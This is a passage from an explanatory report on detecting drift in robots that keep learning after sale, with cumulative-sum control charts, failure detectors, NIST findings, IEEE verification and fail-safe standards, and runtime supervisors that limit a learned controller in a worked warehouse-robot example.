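| 9 | 74 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 75 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 11 | 77 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 12 | 74 | 1.50 | 5.25 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the ninth day of the new behaviour, although no single day is unusual. Over those nine days the robot passes people about 4.3 cm closer than in the baseline, so the maker learns of the change before it exceeds the tolerance.

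Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. With k at 0.5 the target is one standard deviation, or 4 cm here, just inside the five-centimetre tolerance. The limit h then sets the balance between delay and false alarms. A table published by SAS, a statistics-software company, gives the average number of samples before an alarm. For a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 it includes these values:

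| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Days to alarm, h = 5 | Days to alarm, h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 930.89 | 2553.11 |
| 0.25 | 141.69 | 250.80 |
| 0.5 | 38.01 | 51.34 |
| 1 | 10.38 | 12.37 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 4.68 |

The rough figure of ten days holds up. With one chart per robot, one false alarm every 931 days becomes one about every 4.7 days across a fleet of 200. If the maker also wants to know when robots keep further from people than before, it needs a two-sided chart, which halves the interval between false alarms. With six one-sided charts per robot, the fleet produces about nine false alarms a week. Raising h to 6 reduces that to roughly three and adds only two days to the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which looks worthwhile for a fleet of this size.

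These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. SigmaXL, another software company, notes that its run-length calculations treat the mean and standard deviation as known and the shift as present from the start. Such calculations also normally assume that each day is independent of the others, which is not true in a warehouse. A sale can crowd the aisles for two weeks, bringing every robot closer to people and raising all the totals at once. Comparing Mondays with Mondays helps, as does adjusting for the number of people present. It would still be sensible to test the rule on old records and count the false alarms.

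A simpler rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single day falls more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, compares this rule with a two-sided cumulative sum. The simple rule takes 43.89 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, against 10.38 for the sum, and gives more false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly quicker, at 2.00 days against 2.57, so many users run both. The chapter also describes a "headstart" for a process that has just restarted after a correction, in case the correction didn't work. Starting the total at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift to 6.35 days. A maker could use the headstart after replacing a gripper pad or withdrawing an update.

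ISO 7870-4 is the ISO standard for the cumulative sum method. According to iTeh's *Control charts*, it covers decision rules, run lengths and the headstart, with motor voltages as a worked example. The method can also be combined with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that computed MMD repeatedly on audio recordings used to detect COVID-19 and ran a cumulative sum on the results. A robot maker could do the same with each day's distances, forces and task times.

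Ten days is still a long time for a robot that gets a new controller every seven, because the version that caused the alarm may already have been replaced. Pooling data across the fleet helps, since an update reaches every robot at about the same time. If the robots' daily variations were independent, averaging the standardised values of 200 robots would reduce the noise by a factor of about 14. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation on each robot would then be three and a half times the noise in the fleet average, and a cumulative sum would detect it in two or three days. The real gain would be smaller, because sales rushes affect many sites at once. Moved shelves and worn pads affect too few robots to show up in the average, so the maker needs individual charts to detect local changes as well as a fleet chart to detect bad updates.

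### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Many monitoring tools compare this week with last week, which is convenient because nobody has to keep old data or explain seasonal changes. This comparison can miss gradual drift, such as when each weekly update brings the warehouse robot one centimetre closer to people, a quarter of a standard deviation.

Against a fixed baseline, and ignoring daily noise, z is 0.25 in the first week, which is below the allowance. In the second week z equals the allowance, so the total is still zero. In the third week the total rises by 0.25 a day and reaches 1.75. In the fourth it rises by 0.5 a day and passes 5 on day 28, when the robot is 4 cm closer than the accepted version.

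If the maker refreshes the baseline every week, z stays at 0.25 indefinitely, because each week the robot is one centimetre closer to people than the week before. The total would never leave zero without noise, so an alarm comes only by chance, after an average of about 142 days (20 weeks) according to the SAS table. By then the robot is some 20 cm closer to people, but the comparison with the previous week still shows a change of one centimetre. Software that also resets the total at each refresh would do worse. A baseline of only seven days would also do worse, because its typical error of 1.5 cm is larger than the weekly change.

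A fixed baseline is inconvenient when a site changes for good reasons. If staff move shelves, for example, the alarm may keep sounding until somebody checks the new layout and sets new reference values.

### Experiments on sudden failure

Most detection research on learned robot controllers works on a scale of seconds. If something goes wrong while the robot is folding a towel or carrying a hammer, the detector should raise an alarm before the run ends.

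Sentinel, a runtime monitor that Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two parts, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes. The first part detects erratic behaviour. The robot's controller plans a short series of movements, carries out the beginning and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel generates many versions of each plan and measures how much the two sets differ where they overlap. *EVE* (2025) built on this idea, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the difference, and found that the scores separated failed from successful runs on six benchmark tasks. The second part of Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, since a robot can consistently repeat a useless movement. According to the 2026 account, erratic behaviour and lack of progress may not cover every failure, and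 combining the detectors could increase false alarms.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tried to make detection faster. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs, so it doesn't need examples of every way a robot can fail. It scores each moment of a run, usually from what the robot observes, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold that varies during the task. They tested it on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. The changes they introduced were abrupt. In simulation, they moved a camera 10 cm upwards mid-run. On the real robot, somebody pulled the towel away after the first fold, or the run began with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, or with a green towel although the training data contained only white and grey ones.

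The best version in each case reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 50%. The average best detection time was shorter than a successful run. Sentinel's consistency score, which Xu and colleagues ran without the vision-language part, usually raised an alarm only after an average successful run would have finished. It needed 256 predicted plans at every step and took 1.45 seconds to compute, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their best score.

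Those are respectable results for research, but a detector with 76% accuracy would tire warehouse staff with false alarms. If a robot made 1,000 picks and 20 failed, a detector that was right about 76% of both the failed and the successful picks would catch about 15 failures and raise about 235 false alarms.

How these detectors set their threshold matters even more for a learning robot. Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the scores of successful runs so that new successful runs should exceed it at most a stated share of the time, say 5%. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains for a similar detector, this guarantee holds only if the old and new runs are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that the guarantee may not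 hold if the conditions of use change. When a robot is updated weekly, the order of its runs does carry information, so its maker can't assume that a threshold set last month still gives the same false-alarm rate.

In the towel experiments, Xu and colleagues set the threshold with runs from ordinary conditions, then changed the starting conditions on the real robot. Most methods did worse, and at times a detector marked almost every successful run as a failure. Thresholds set with successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but this is another form of refreshing the baseline. Many of the "successful" runs in the changed conditions were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some of them perhaps should have counted as failures. A maker looking for drift would want to know about those runs, but recalibration would make the detector accept them.

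Later work also looks for failures within a single run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two detectors does, and tests this combination on six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began, which is a stricter test than checking whether the alarm came before the end of the run. Neither design tests whether a robot's behaviour has changed over several weeks while it still succeeds at its tasks.

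### Experiments on slow change

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested the same detectors on sudden and gradual changes. They used a simulated lunar lander with a frozen controller, so the experiment concerns changes in the machine and its surroundings, not in what it has learned. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Every fault began at step 166 of a flight lasting at most 500 steps. Sudden changes took full effect at once, while in the gradual case the lander's response grew over 200 steps, to imitate lost lubricant or a stiffening joint.

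Each detector's score is the chance that it ranked a reading taken after the fault as more abnormal than one from the same moment of a normal flight. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same detector scored highest on both the sudden change in response (0.927) and the gradual one (0.869). It predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action, then measures the prediction error. Abrupt sensor faults were far easier to detect, with scores of 0.998 or better. Because the scores involve no alarm threshold, they do not show how many false alarms to expect per day.

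The hardest fault to detect altered the lander's response only while its main engine fired, and the best detector scored just 0.636 on it. A robot that has changed only at blind corners poses much the same problem, which supports keeping separate records for separate situations.

The cumulative sum, recommended above, averaged 0.495 over the nine faults, no better than guessing, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well on sustained shifts. The average includes faults for which the method was a poor choice, and it was summing deviations within a flight of a few hundred steps, not daily summaries from a stable process. The run-length table still holds when its assumptions are met, because it follows from them mathematically. But the result shows that summing is useless if the quantity being summed barely responds to the change. A maker should therefore test its chosen signals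 with deliberate changes, such as running a robot with a worn pad, before relying on the chart.

Outside robotics, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) measured delay on a stream of images fed to a classifier. Its system detected a sudden shift after 15 steps on average, a fast ramp after 16 and a slow ramp after 19. Recovery took 58 steps after a sudden shift but 72 after a slow ramp, because the system stepped up its checks and corrections later when the damage built up slowly. If robots behave similarly, the response deadline may deserve as much attention as the detector. No published trial yet seems to have followed a physical robot through weeks of learning and reported how soon a monitor detected drift and how often it was wrong.

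### What NIST found

Current practice is not much better documented. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They judged best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after release to be as immature as the terminology. The unsolved problems they list include detecting drift, setting baselines and deviation thresholds, and tracking performance over long periods, which requires extra logging and a long wait for results.

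The NIST document collects problems and opinions and does not recommend a method. It concentrates on generative AI, such as chatbots, though it describes the concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Some of the problems it reports are milder for robots. Participants complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to check a system's output against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), likewise reports that correct answers are often unavailable in use, so engineers track changes in inputs or predictions instead. A robot's scanner measures separation distance directly, so nobody has to label it. Judging whether a robot chose the right garment, however, raises the same problem as checking a chatbot's output.

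Other difficulties apply fully to learning robots. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to monitor, who should do it or who should correct any problems, and one participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

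## IEEE guidance on verifying a robot again after it has learned

A drift chart can show that a robot passes closer to people than it used to, but not whether the new distance is acceptable. To find that out, the maker has to verify the robot again. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. The paper gives the shared view of an IEEE Robotics and Automation Society working group with members from industry, universities and government. It leaves aside validation, which means checking whether the requirements are the right ones.

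### From a requirement to a test

Requirements often start out too broad to test directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing this on the road would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time. The maker of the warehouse robot has the same problem. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the maker needs about three million accident-free hours to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million. A fleet of 200 robots, each working 16 hours a day, would take more than two and a half years to collect those hours. If the controller changes every week, each version runs for only 22,400 hours. Even if none of those hours include an accident, the maker can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about one per 7,500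 hours.

Engineers therefore split the requirement into narrower ones for the sensors, the control system and the motors, which together should meet the original. Sometimes they can write a requirement in mathematical notation and prove that the system meets it. For complex systems they more often run tests, prove properties of a simplified model, or simulate many runs. Simulation is particularly useful when a failed test could hurt somebody.

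The split can go wrong when one part of the robot learns. Suppose the warehouse robot must stop at least 50 cm from a person standing in the aisle. Its scanner triggers at 1.7 m, it takes 0.3 seconds to react, and it brakes at 1.5 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = 0.3v + v² / (2 × 1.5)

At 1.5 m/s the robot needs 1.20 m to stop, so it stops exactly 50 cm short of the person. If an update raises its cornering speed to 1.8 m/s, it needs 1.62 m and stops 8 cm short. (The figures are illustrative, and a real design would also allow for people who keep walking.) The scanner still triggers at 1.7 m and the brakes are as strong as before, so both would pass their own tests. The new steering component might pass its tests too, if they only check that the robot reaches the right shelf without hitting anything. Only a test of the whole robot,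 or a calculation like this one, would reveal the failure.

### Which results an update invalidates

According to Leahy and colleagues, verification must show that a system behaves as intended at first and will continue to do so as it evolves. The original evidence can become weaker if a learning component changes its behaviour or the system operates somewhere other than where engineers verified it. They propose that the system itself should assess how much such changes have weakened its verification and respond, for example by warning users that it has become less reliable.

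To do this, the robot would need a record of its own verification. Leahy and colleagues point to the "dynamic assurance case" as a step in that direction. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the dynamic version, the requirements and their links to other records can change after deployment. A very simple one for the warehouse robot might contain entries like these:

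| Result from the acceptance tests | What it depends on | After a new steering component | After the shelves move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects a person at 1.7 m | Scanner and its mounting | Keep | Check for new blind spots |
| The robot stops within 1.2 m | Cornering speed, load, brakes, floor | Repeat | Repeat if it now corners faster |
| The robot passes people at 80 cm or more at blind corners | Steering component, layout | Repeat | Repeat |
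| The gripper stays below its force limit | Grasping component, pad | Keep | Keep |

For weekly updates from the maker, this could be a spreadsheet that an engineer checks before each release. It would save a good deal of testing, since a new steering component does not affect half the rows. The weak point is the second column, because an engineer may not realise that the steering component affects the speed and therefore the stopping distance, and would then keep a result that no longer holds.

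Leahy and colleagues also imagine a robot that verifies itself again after a change by running its own simulations or tests. They acknowledge that the component doing this would itself need to be verified. Robo-COP's adoption check is a limited version of this idea, but a candidate controller could outperform the current one yet bring the robot too close to people. Robots that adapt while operating will still need some automatic check, because they have no releases for an engineer to examine.

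### P2817, the draft guide

IEEE's most direct work on the subject is P2817, the *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*. A working group of the Robotics and Automation Society is drafting it, with Signe Redfield as chair. The project page, IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, gives its scope. Users will be able to define a verification process of their own, for components and for the whole system, according to their needs and resources. The guide is to cover challenges and best practices in four areas:

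- developing specifications
- verification at all levels of abstraction
- integration with fault management and runtime assurance
- evidence for licensing, certification and assurance

*IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that introduces the draft guide, says in its abstract that the verification process should also reflect the system's complexity and the uncertainty of its surroundings. The paper sets out to explain why full verification is hard to achieve. The guide, then, is meant to help a maker choose what to check and how, and it presumably won't prescribe one test for every robot.

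IEEE's *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* reproduces an older statement of scope and purpose, from 2022, that describes the planned structure in more detail. The guide was to provide a conceptual model for developing new verification processes, followed by templates for users with different techniques available, with criteria for choosing between them. It was also to list the types of tool that belong in any verification toolbox, such as tools that measure how completely a set of tests covers a system. It was to apply to robots and "immobots" (roughly, autonomous systems that stay put), both singly and in groups.

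A maker with a simulator and a test aisle, but no specialists in mathematical proof, might choose a template that combines simulated and physical runs. Each week it could simulate thousands of corners, then send a robot past a dummy at a real corner. If the robot kept to the minimum distance in about 300 independent physical runs, that would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such runs are too close. These runs would take one robot a few days, or several robots an afternoon.

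The danger in letting users tailor the process to their resources is that a small firm could do very little testing and still truthfully say it had followed the guide. Since a guide sets no mandatory minimum, any objection would have to come from a customer, insurer or regulator who reads the firm's process and asks what it fails to test.

#### Learning components and training data

The 2022 statement extends the best practices from the lowest-level components up to the "highest level learning or decision making elements". It includes verifying the inputs to learning algorithms, such as training data. For the warehouse robot, this means checking each week's recordings before they are used for training. By comparing the passing distances in those recordings with the baseline, the maker could find a habit of tight cornering before training spread it to the whole fleet.

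Good data does not guarantee a good controller, however, so the maker still has to test the controller after training. For example, a check of the recordings would miss the effect of training order that Li and colleagues found in their driving planners. Checking the data is also harder for a robot that adapts on the spot, because new data arrives all day and no engineer sees it first. An automatic filter would have to check it, and the maker would then need to verify the filter.

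It is uncertain how much of this the guide will contain. The current scope statement does not mention learning or training data, although "all levels of abstraction" could include them. An earlier statement does mention them, but it predates the project authorisation that IEEE SA approved in September 2024, so it shows what the working group originally planned, and the draft may have changed since. Neither statement mentions repeating verification after an update. The best sign that the guide will be useful after an update is *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026), a magazine article on the draft. Its summary describes recommended practices for various stakeholders at any stage of a system's life, which ought to include the years after sale.

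#### Fault management, runtime assurance and evidence

The current scope adds runtime assurance and fault management, which the 2022 wording did not name. Both matter more for a robot that keeps learning than for one that has stopped. Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe while it works, typically with a runtime monitor and a supervisor. The supervisor is a simpler, separately verified controller that can restrict or replace the learned one. Fault management covers detecting, isolating and recovering from failures.

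Suppose the warehouse robot has a supervisor that caps its speed at 1.5 m/s near corners. The steering component may learn to command 1.8 m/s, but the robot still needs only 1.20 m to stop. The maker can verify the cap once and then check each week that the update has not changed the supervisor, instead of repeating the stopping test for every version of the steering component. This avoids retesting only for behaviour the supervisor controls, and a speed cap does not affect how tightly the robot turns or how hard it grips. A maker that wants to update often therefore has a strong reason to put as many safety requirements as it can under fixed, verifiable limits. IEEE 7009, which StandICT.eu lists as a standard on fail-safe mechanisms, deals with designing such protection.

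The other addition is evidence for licensing and certification. For a robot that changes weekly, a test report is of little use unless it identifies the version of each component, the limits in force and the site or simulator where the test took place. Without these details, an assessor can't tell whether the results apply to the robot now in use. IEEE SA's related *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines testable levels of transparency.

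#### Whether the guide is finished

In a paper accepted in April 2026, Arab and colleagues wrote that P2817 would come out that year. In June, Redfield and colleagues described it as "approaching completion" after six years. It was not on IEEE SA's *03-Jun-2026 RevCom Agenda* (2026), which lists the finished drafts up for review at that month's meeting. It was also not among the new standards in IEEE SA's (2026) approvals for 4 June, 20 July and 17 September.

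The New Standards Committee of IEEE SA (2025) recommended extending the P2817 project until 31 December 2026, and the committee's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (IEEE SA, 2026) contains no request for more time. So P2817 was apparently still a draft in mid-September. The committee that reviews finished drafts planned to meet again in the week of 21 September, so approval before the end of the year was still possible. Until IEEE publishes the standard, a robot maker can't properly claim to follow it.

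### Problems that remain open

*Grand Challenges*, the earlier paper by Leahy and colleagues, shares four authors, including Redfield, with the conference paper on P2817, so it is a reasonable indication of the difficulties the working group has in mind. *Grand Challenges* deliberately sets AI aside, calling it "somewhat orthogonal" to the verification of autonomous systems and noting that others have addressed it, but most of the problems it describes become harder when the controller learns.

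One task is to specify reasonable behaviour. People expect a robot to give a picker on a ladder more room than one who is standing still, but the maker has to turn that expectation into numbers before it can verify that the robot meets it. With a frozen controller, a gap in the specification may do no harm for years because the robot happens to behave well. Retraining can remove that good behaviour without breaking any written requirement. If leaving extra room around ladders slows the robot down and no requirement covers it, training for speed will tend to reduce that room.

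Another is to recognise when the robot's model of itself or its surroundings has become wrong. Autonomous systems often plan with a model of how they move, brake and perceive. A robot may leave the conditions its makers intended, or it may stay within them but model them incorrectly. On a freshly polished floor, for instance, the warehouse robot could still predict a stopping distance of 1.2 m and slide past it. Leahy and colleagues say that neither runtime monitoring nor out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data) was designed to identify this kind of mismatch. The mismatch makes verification harder because engineers often verify requirements against a model, and if the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real robot.

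The car industry uses an operational design domain to list the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions for which a driving system is designed. Leahy and colleagues want something similar for robots in less orderly places, such as homes. For a learning robot, someone would also need to be responsible for the list. If an update teaches the warehouse robot to handle glass bottles, that person has to decide whether bottles are now within its validated limits, and test the robot with them, before a customer does.

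A monitor can detect that a vehicle no longer slows down as quickly as required, but even a good one doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. The designer has to choose the fallback in advance and verify it too, including for cases where the originally intended behaviour is no longer possible.

Ordinary software practices also transfer poorly to robots that learn. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run, to see how thorough the tests are. Leahy and colleagues call for equivalents for the models that autonomy software relies on. With a neural network, a single camera image typically runs almost all the code, so coverage would be close to 100% after one test and would stay there after an update that changed every weight.

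Although they set AI aside, they comment briefly that verifying decisions made with opaque AI is an unsolved problem, since the systems may be huge and dynamic and any assumption about the distribution of data will very likely be wrong. *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* (2026) describes a workshop on the subject at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026. One of the workshop's aims is to identify cases in which autonomy without AI is preferable because it is easier to verify. Approaching a blind corner looks like such a case, because a fixed rule to slow down would need verifying only once, and the robot could go on learning about garments.

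Leahy and colleagues call an assembly-plant robot automated, rather than autonomous, if its surroundings are so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it does. The 2022 statement for P2817 likewise concentrates on autonomous systems. But a robot arm that retrains itself can become unpredictable even inside a safety cage, so its maker should not assume that the cage makes one verification enough.

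### What the humanoid study group adds

The IEEE humanoid study group's report focuses on classification, stability and human-robot interaction. Prather and Keller recommend a shared classification so that standards bodies can tell how a humanoid relates to other robots, what it should be able to do and which standards apply. They call stability the critical bottleneck, where performance metrics and safety tests are most urgently needed. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stand safely when switched off. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, and the average current model weighs 66 kg, so a failure could injure anyone beside it.

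The report calls for guidance on human-robot interaction, covering physical contact, effects on people's work and whether people feel safe. A lifelike shape can lead people to expect more intelligence and understanding than the robot has. A person who trusts a humanoid too much as a result may be slow to notice drift in its behaviour.

The report's three themes do not include learning after sale, software updates or long-term monitoring, and none of its chapter titles mentions them. Its discussion of risk does note that humanoids must adapt to changing human surroundings and that a software fault can directly affect people's safety.

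The recommendations could still help with verification after an update. If standards bodies agreed on how to measure a humanoid's recovery from a shove, a maker could record the result for the accepted version and repeat the measurement on every new walking controller. An agreed classification would also make it harder for a maker to pass off a new skill as a routine improvement. For example, an update might enable a laundry-folding humanoid to help an elderly person out of bed, which the report notes is beyond the current standard for robots that work near people.

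### Two documents on life after release

VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2021) covers the period after sale. VDE is a German association for electrical and information technology, and this part of its multi-part application guide, VDE-AR-E 2842-61-6, is subtitled "After release of the solution". According to its abstract, it includes requirements for production, sales, operation, maintenance, repair and retirement. It follows a reference lifecycle modelled on standards such as IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, and aims both to achieve and to maintain a system's performance, intended behaviour and trustworthiness.

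The word "maintain" is important for a learning robot because it means the maker has to keep up the intended behaviour after release. The abstract also expressly includes systems with elements of AI, and suggests that the guide could become a basis for assessing conformity. It gives no limit on how much a controller may change before somebody must verify it again, and no schedule for checks. Judging by the two scope statements, VDE's document covers work after release more clearly than P2817 does, but a maker would need the full text to learn what that work is.

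The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK professional network, offers guidance that focuses more specifically on systems that use machine learning. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B) is free to read and reuse, and sets out objectives at three levels. For the warehouse robot, the lowest level covers the calculation that turns a camera image into a grasp. The middle level covers the checks around these calculations, such as whether a planned route is sensible. The top level covers what the robot as a whole should and should not do among the pickers.

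This arrangement suits weekly updates because retraining changes the lowest level but not the requirements at the top, so it is clear what the new version has to satisfy. One top-level objective is to define "acceptably safe behaviour" for the platform. At the middle level, one objective is for the system to tolerate inputs inconsistent with those it was trained on, and a group of objectives has the heading "Adaptation".

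The club does not prescribe how to meet the objectives. It offers examples, and expects users to provide evidence that they have met each objective or to argue why a superficial treatment is enough. Like P2817, this leaves the maker a lot of freedom, but a maker who skips something has to put the reason in writing, where an assessor can challenge it. The main reservation comes from the club itself. Several projects have applied the objectives, but their justification is still more theoretical than practical, and the club does not yet consider them "proven through use". (Medical devices may get something more specialised, since IEEE SA (2025) has a project, P3191, on post-market surveillance of those that use machine learning.)

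The Safety Critical Systems Club also separates the data that developers use for training and testing from "verification data", which people independent of the development team may use for assurance. It applies the same definitions to continual learning. Keeping the two kinds of data apart is fairly easy for a single release. With 52 releases a year, developers who see which cases a candidate release failed will work on those cases, and after a few months the verification data is no longer independent of development. The people doing the assurance can slow this by regularly adding new cases and telling developers only whether a candidate passed.

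Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe controller will pass, even if every test uses new cases. Suppose an unsafe controller has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker keeps retraining until a candidate passes. If ten unsafe candidates are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To bring that back to about 5%, the maker would need a test strict enough to give each unsafe candidate only a 0.5% chance of passing. The maker would also have to record the candidates that failed, because a log of released versions would not include them.

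## What the robot should do when a monitor raises an alarm

An unsafe controller occasionally passes even a strict test, and a safe one can drift after release if somebody moves the shelves. So the maker has to decide in advance how the robot will respond to an alarm. Leaving that choice to the learned controller would be unwise, because the controller may have caused the alarm.

### Fail-safe design and the supervisor

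A fail-safe machine goes into a safe condition when part of it breaks. Many robot brakes work this way: a spring clamps the brake shut and an electric current holds it open, so a cut wire stops the robot. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes this from fault tolerance. A fail-safe system may end a hazardous operation by withdrawing permission for it to continue. A fault-tolerant system has spare or varied components, so its protection keeps working after one of them fails. The warehouse robot can mostly rely on failing safe, because a stationary robot does little harm. (Its gripper is less simple. It should probably stay shut when the power fails, unless it is holding somebody's finger.)

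Designers usually put a supervisor between a learned controller and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence. The main controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether that action would keep the machine within fixed limits. If so, the action passes through unchanged; otherwise, a simpler back-up controller modifies or replaces it.

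The monitor has to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. For the warehouse robot, let *d* be the distance in metres to a person standing ahead and *v* the speed in metres per second. With the 50 cm minimum and the stopping distance from the earlier example, there are two conditions:

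within the limit now: d ≥ 0.5

able to stay within it: d − (0.3v + v²/3) ≥ 0.5

A robot 1.2 m from the person and moving at 1.5 m/s easily meets the first condition but fails the second, because it needs the whole 1.2 m to stop. A supervisor that enforces the second condition throughout the approach would have slowed the robot to 1.07 m/s by that point, whatever speed the learned controller requested.

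Some supervisors hand control to the back-up completely, while others change the proposed action as little as possible. The second kind keeps the robot working but can hide a problem. A robot whose controller needs 300 corrections a day may still seem to move smoothly to someone watching from the aisle, so the supervisor should log every correction.

The arrangement has saved at least one life, though the system was supervising a human pilot instead of a learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. Its collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

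As with the speed cap, engineers don't have to verify the supervisor again after each weekly update. But Hobbs and colleagues present the supervisor as extra protection, and still expect some confidence in the main controller. The guarantee also depends on an accurate braking figure. If a freshly polished floor reduced braking from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s that began to stop 1.7 m from a person would end up 12.5 cm away from them. To allow for such a floor, the maker would have to cap the speed at about 1.28 m/s.

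*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a stricter version for a robot that inspects nuclear plants. Its safety system runs in parallel with the control system and must be physically separate from it. A warehouse firm may not need that much separation, but the overnight update should at least be unable to overwrite the supervisor.

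### One alarm in the warehouse

Suppose the cumulative sum for passing distance at blind corners crosses its alarm threshold on day 12, as in the earlier example. The robot is passing people about 4 cm closer than it used to, but the scanner still works, so nobody needs to press the emergency stop.

The robot should first slow down. Within the hour, the supervisor lowers the speed cap at corners from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance from 1.20 to 0.63 m. This adds margin but does not correct the drift, because the robot may still pass just as close. An alarm can reasonably tighten a limit automatically, but only a person should be able to loosen one.

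If protective stops keep rising or the robot breaches the 50 cm minimum, it should stop work. If somebody is in its path, it must brake at once. Otherwise, it would be better for fixed software to drive it slowly to a parking bay and set down its load, because a robot that halts at a blind corner becomes an obstacle.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose robot controllers, includes similar steps in its criteria for industrial readiness. The robot should recognise a fault, notify the operator, explain the situation and, if necessary, move to a predefined safe state. It should also rank faults by severity and choose a suitable fallback. If the learned model does the ranking, retraining could change it, so a fixed list is safer for faults that could injure a person.

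Once the robot is parked, a technician restores the accepted version of its software, not just last week's. This includes the network's weights, stored memories and settings. If an update caused the change, the other 199 robots have it too, so the maker should stop distributing the update and withdraw it. If a new layout caused the change, the old software may corner just as tightly as the new.

A person then decides whether the robot can restart. An automatic restart could create a loop in which the lower speed improves the readings, the software lifts the restriction, and the drift returns. The reviewer should know the cause, watch the robot move past a dummy at a real corner while running the restored version, and tell the pickers that the robot will behave differently. The physical test is supported by a project on grasping space debris that Farrell and colleagues describe, in which some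 requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation but experiments on real hardware exposed limitations.

### IEEE 7009-2024 and its extension

IEEE 7009-2024 is IEEE's standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. It is meant to help developers, users and regulators design these mechanisms robustly, transparently and accountably. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind the standard. A maker that claims conformity therefore has requirements to meet. The standard is 45 pages long and free to read.

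The public description gives little indication that the standard covers detection, degradation or learning. IEEE (2024) lists anomalous behaviour, hazardous situations and residual risk among the index terms, but not learning or gradual decline. The working group's literature search included terms for anomalies, deviation, detection, recovery and learning, but Wallace warns that the sources collected did not necessarily influence the standard. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper about the draft, attributes failures to environmental stresses, inadequate models of the environment and worn components. All three can cause drift, but the paper's summary does not mention retraining.

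The project also seems to have scaled back its plans for measurement. An earlier scope statement, in IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong". The published scope has no such scale, so a warehouse operator may not be able to use the standard to compare two robots by grade.

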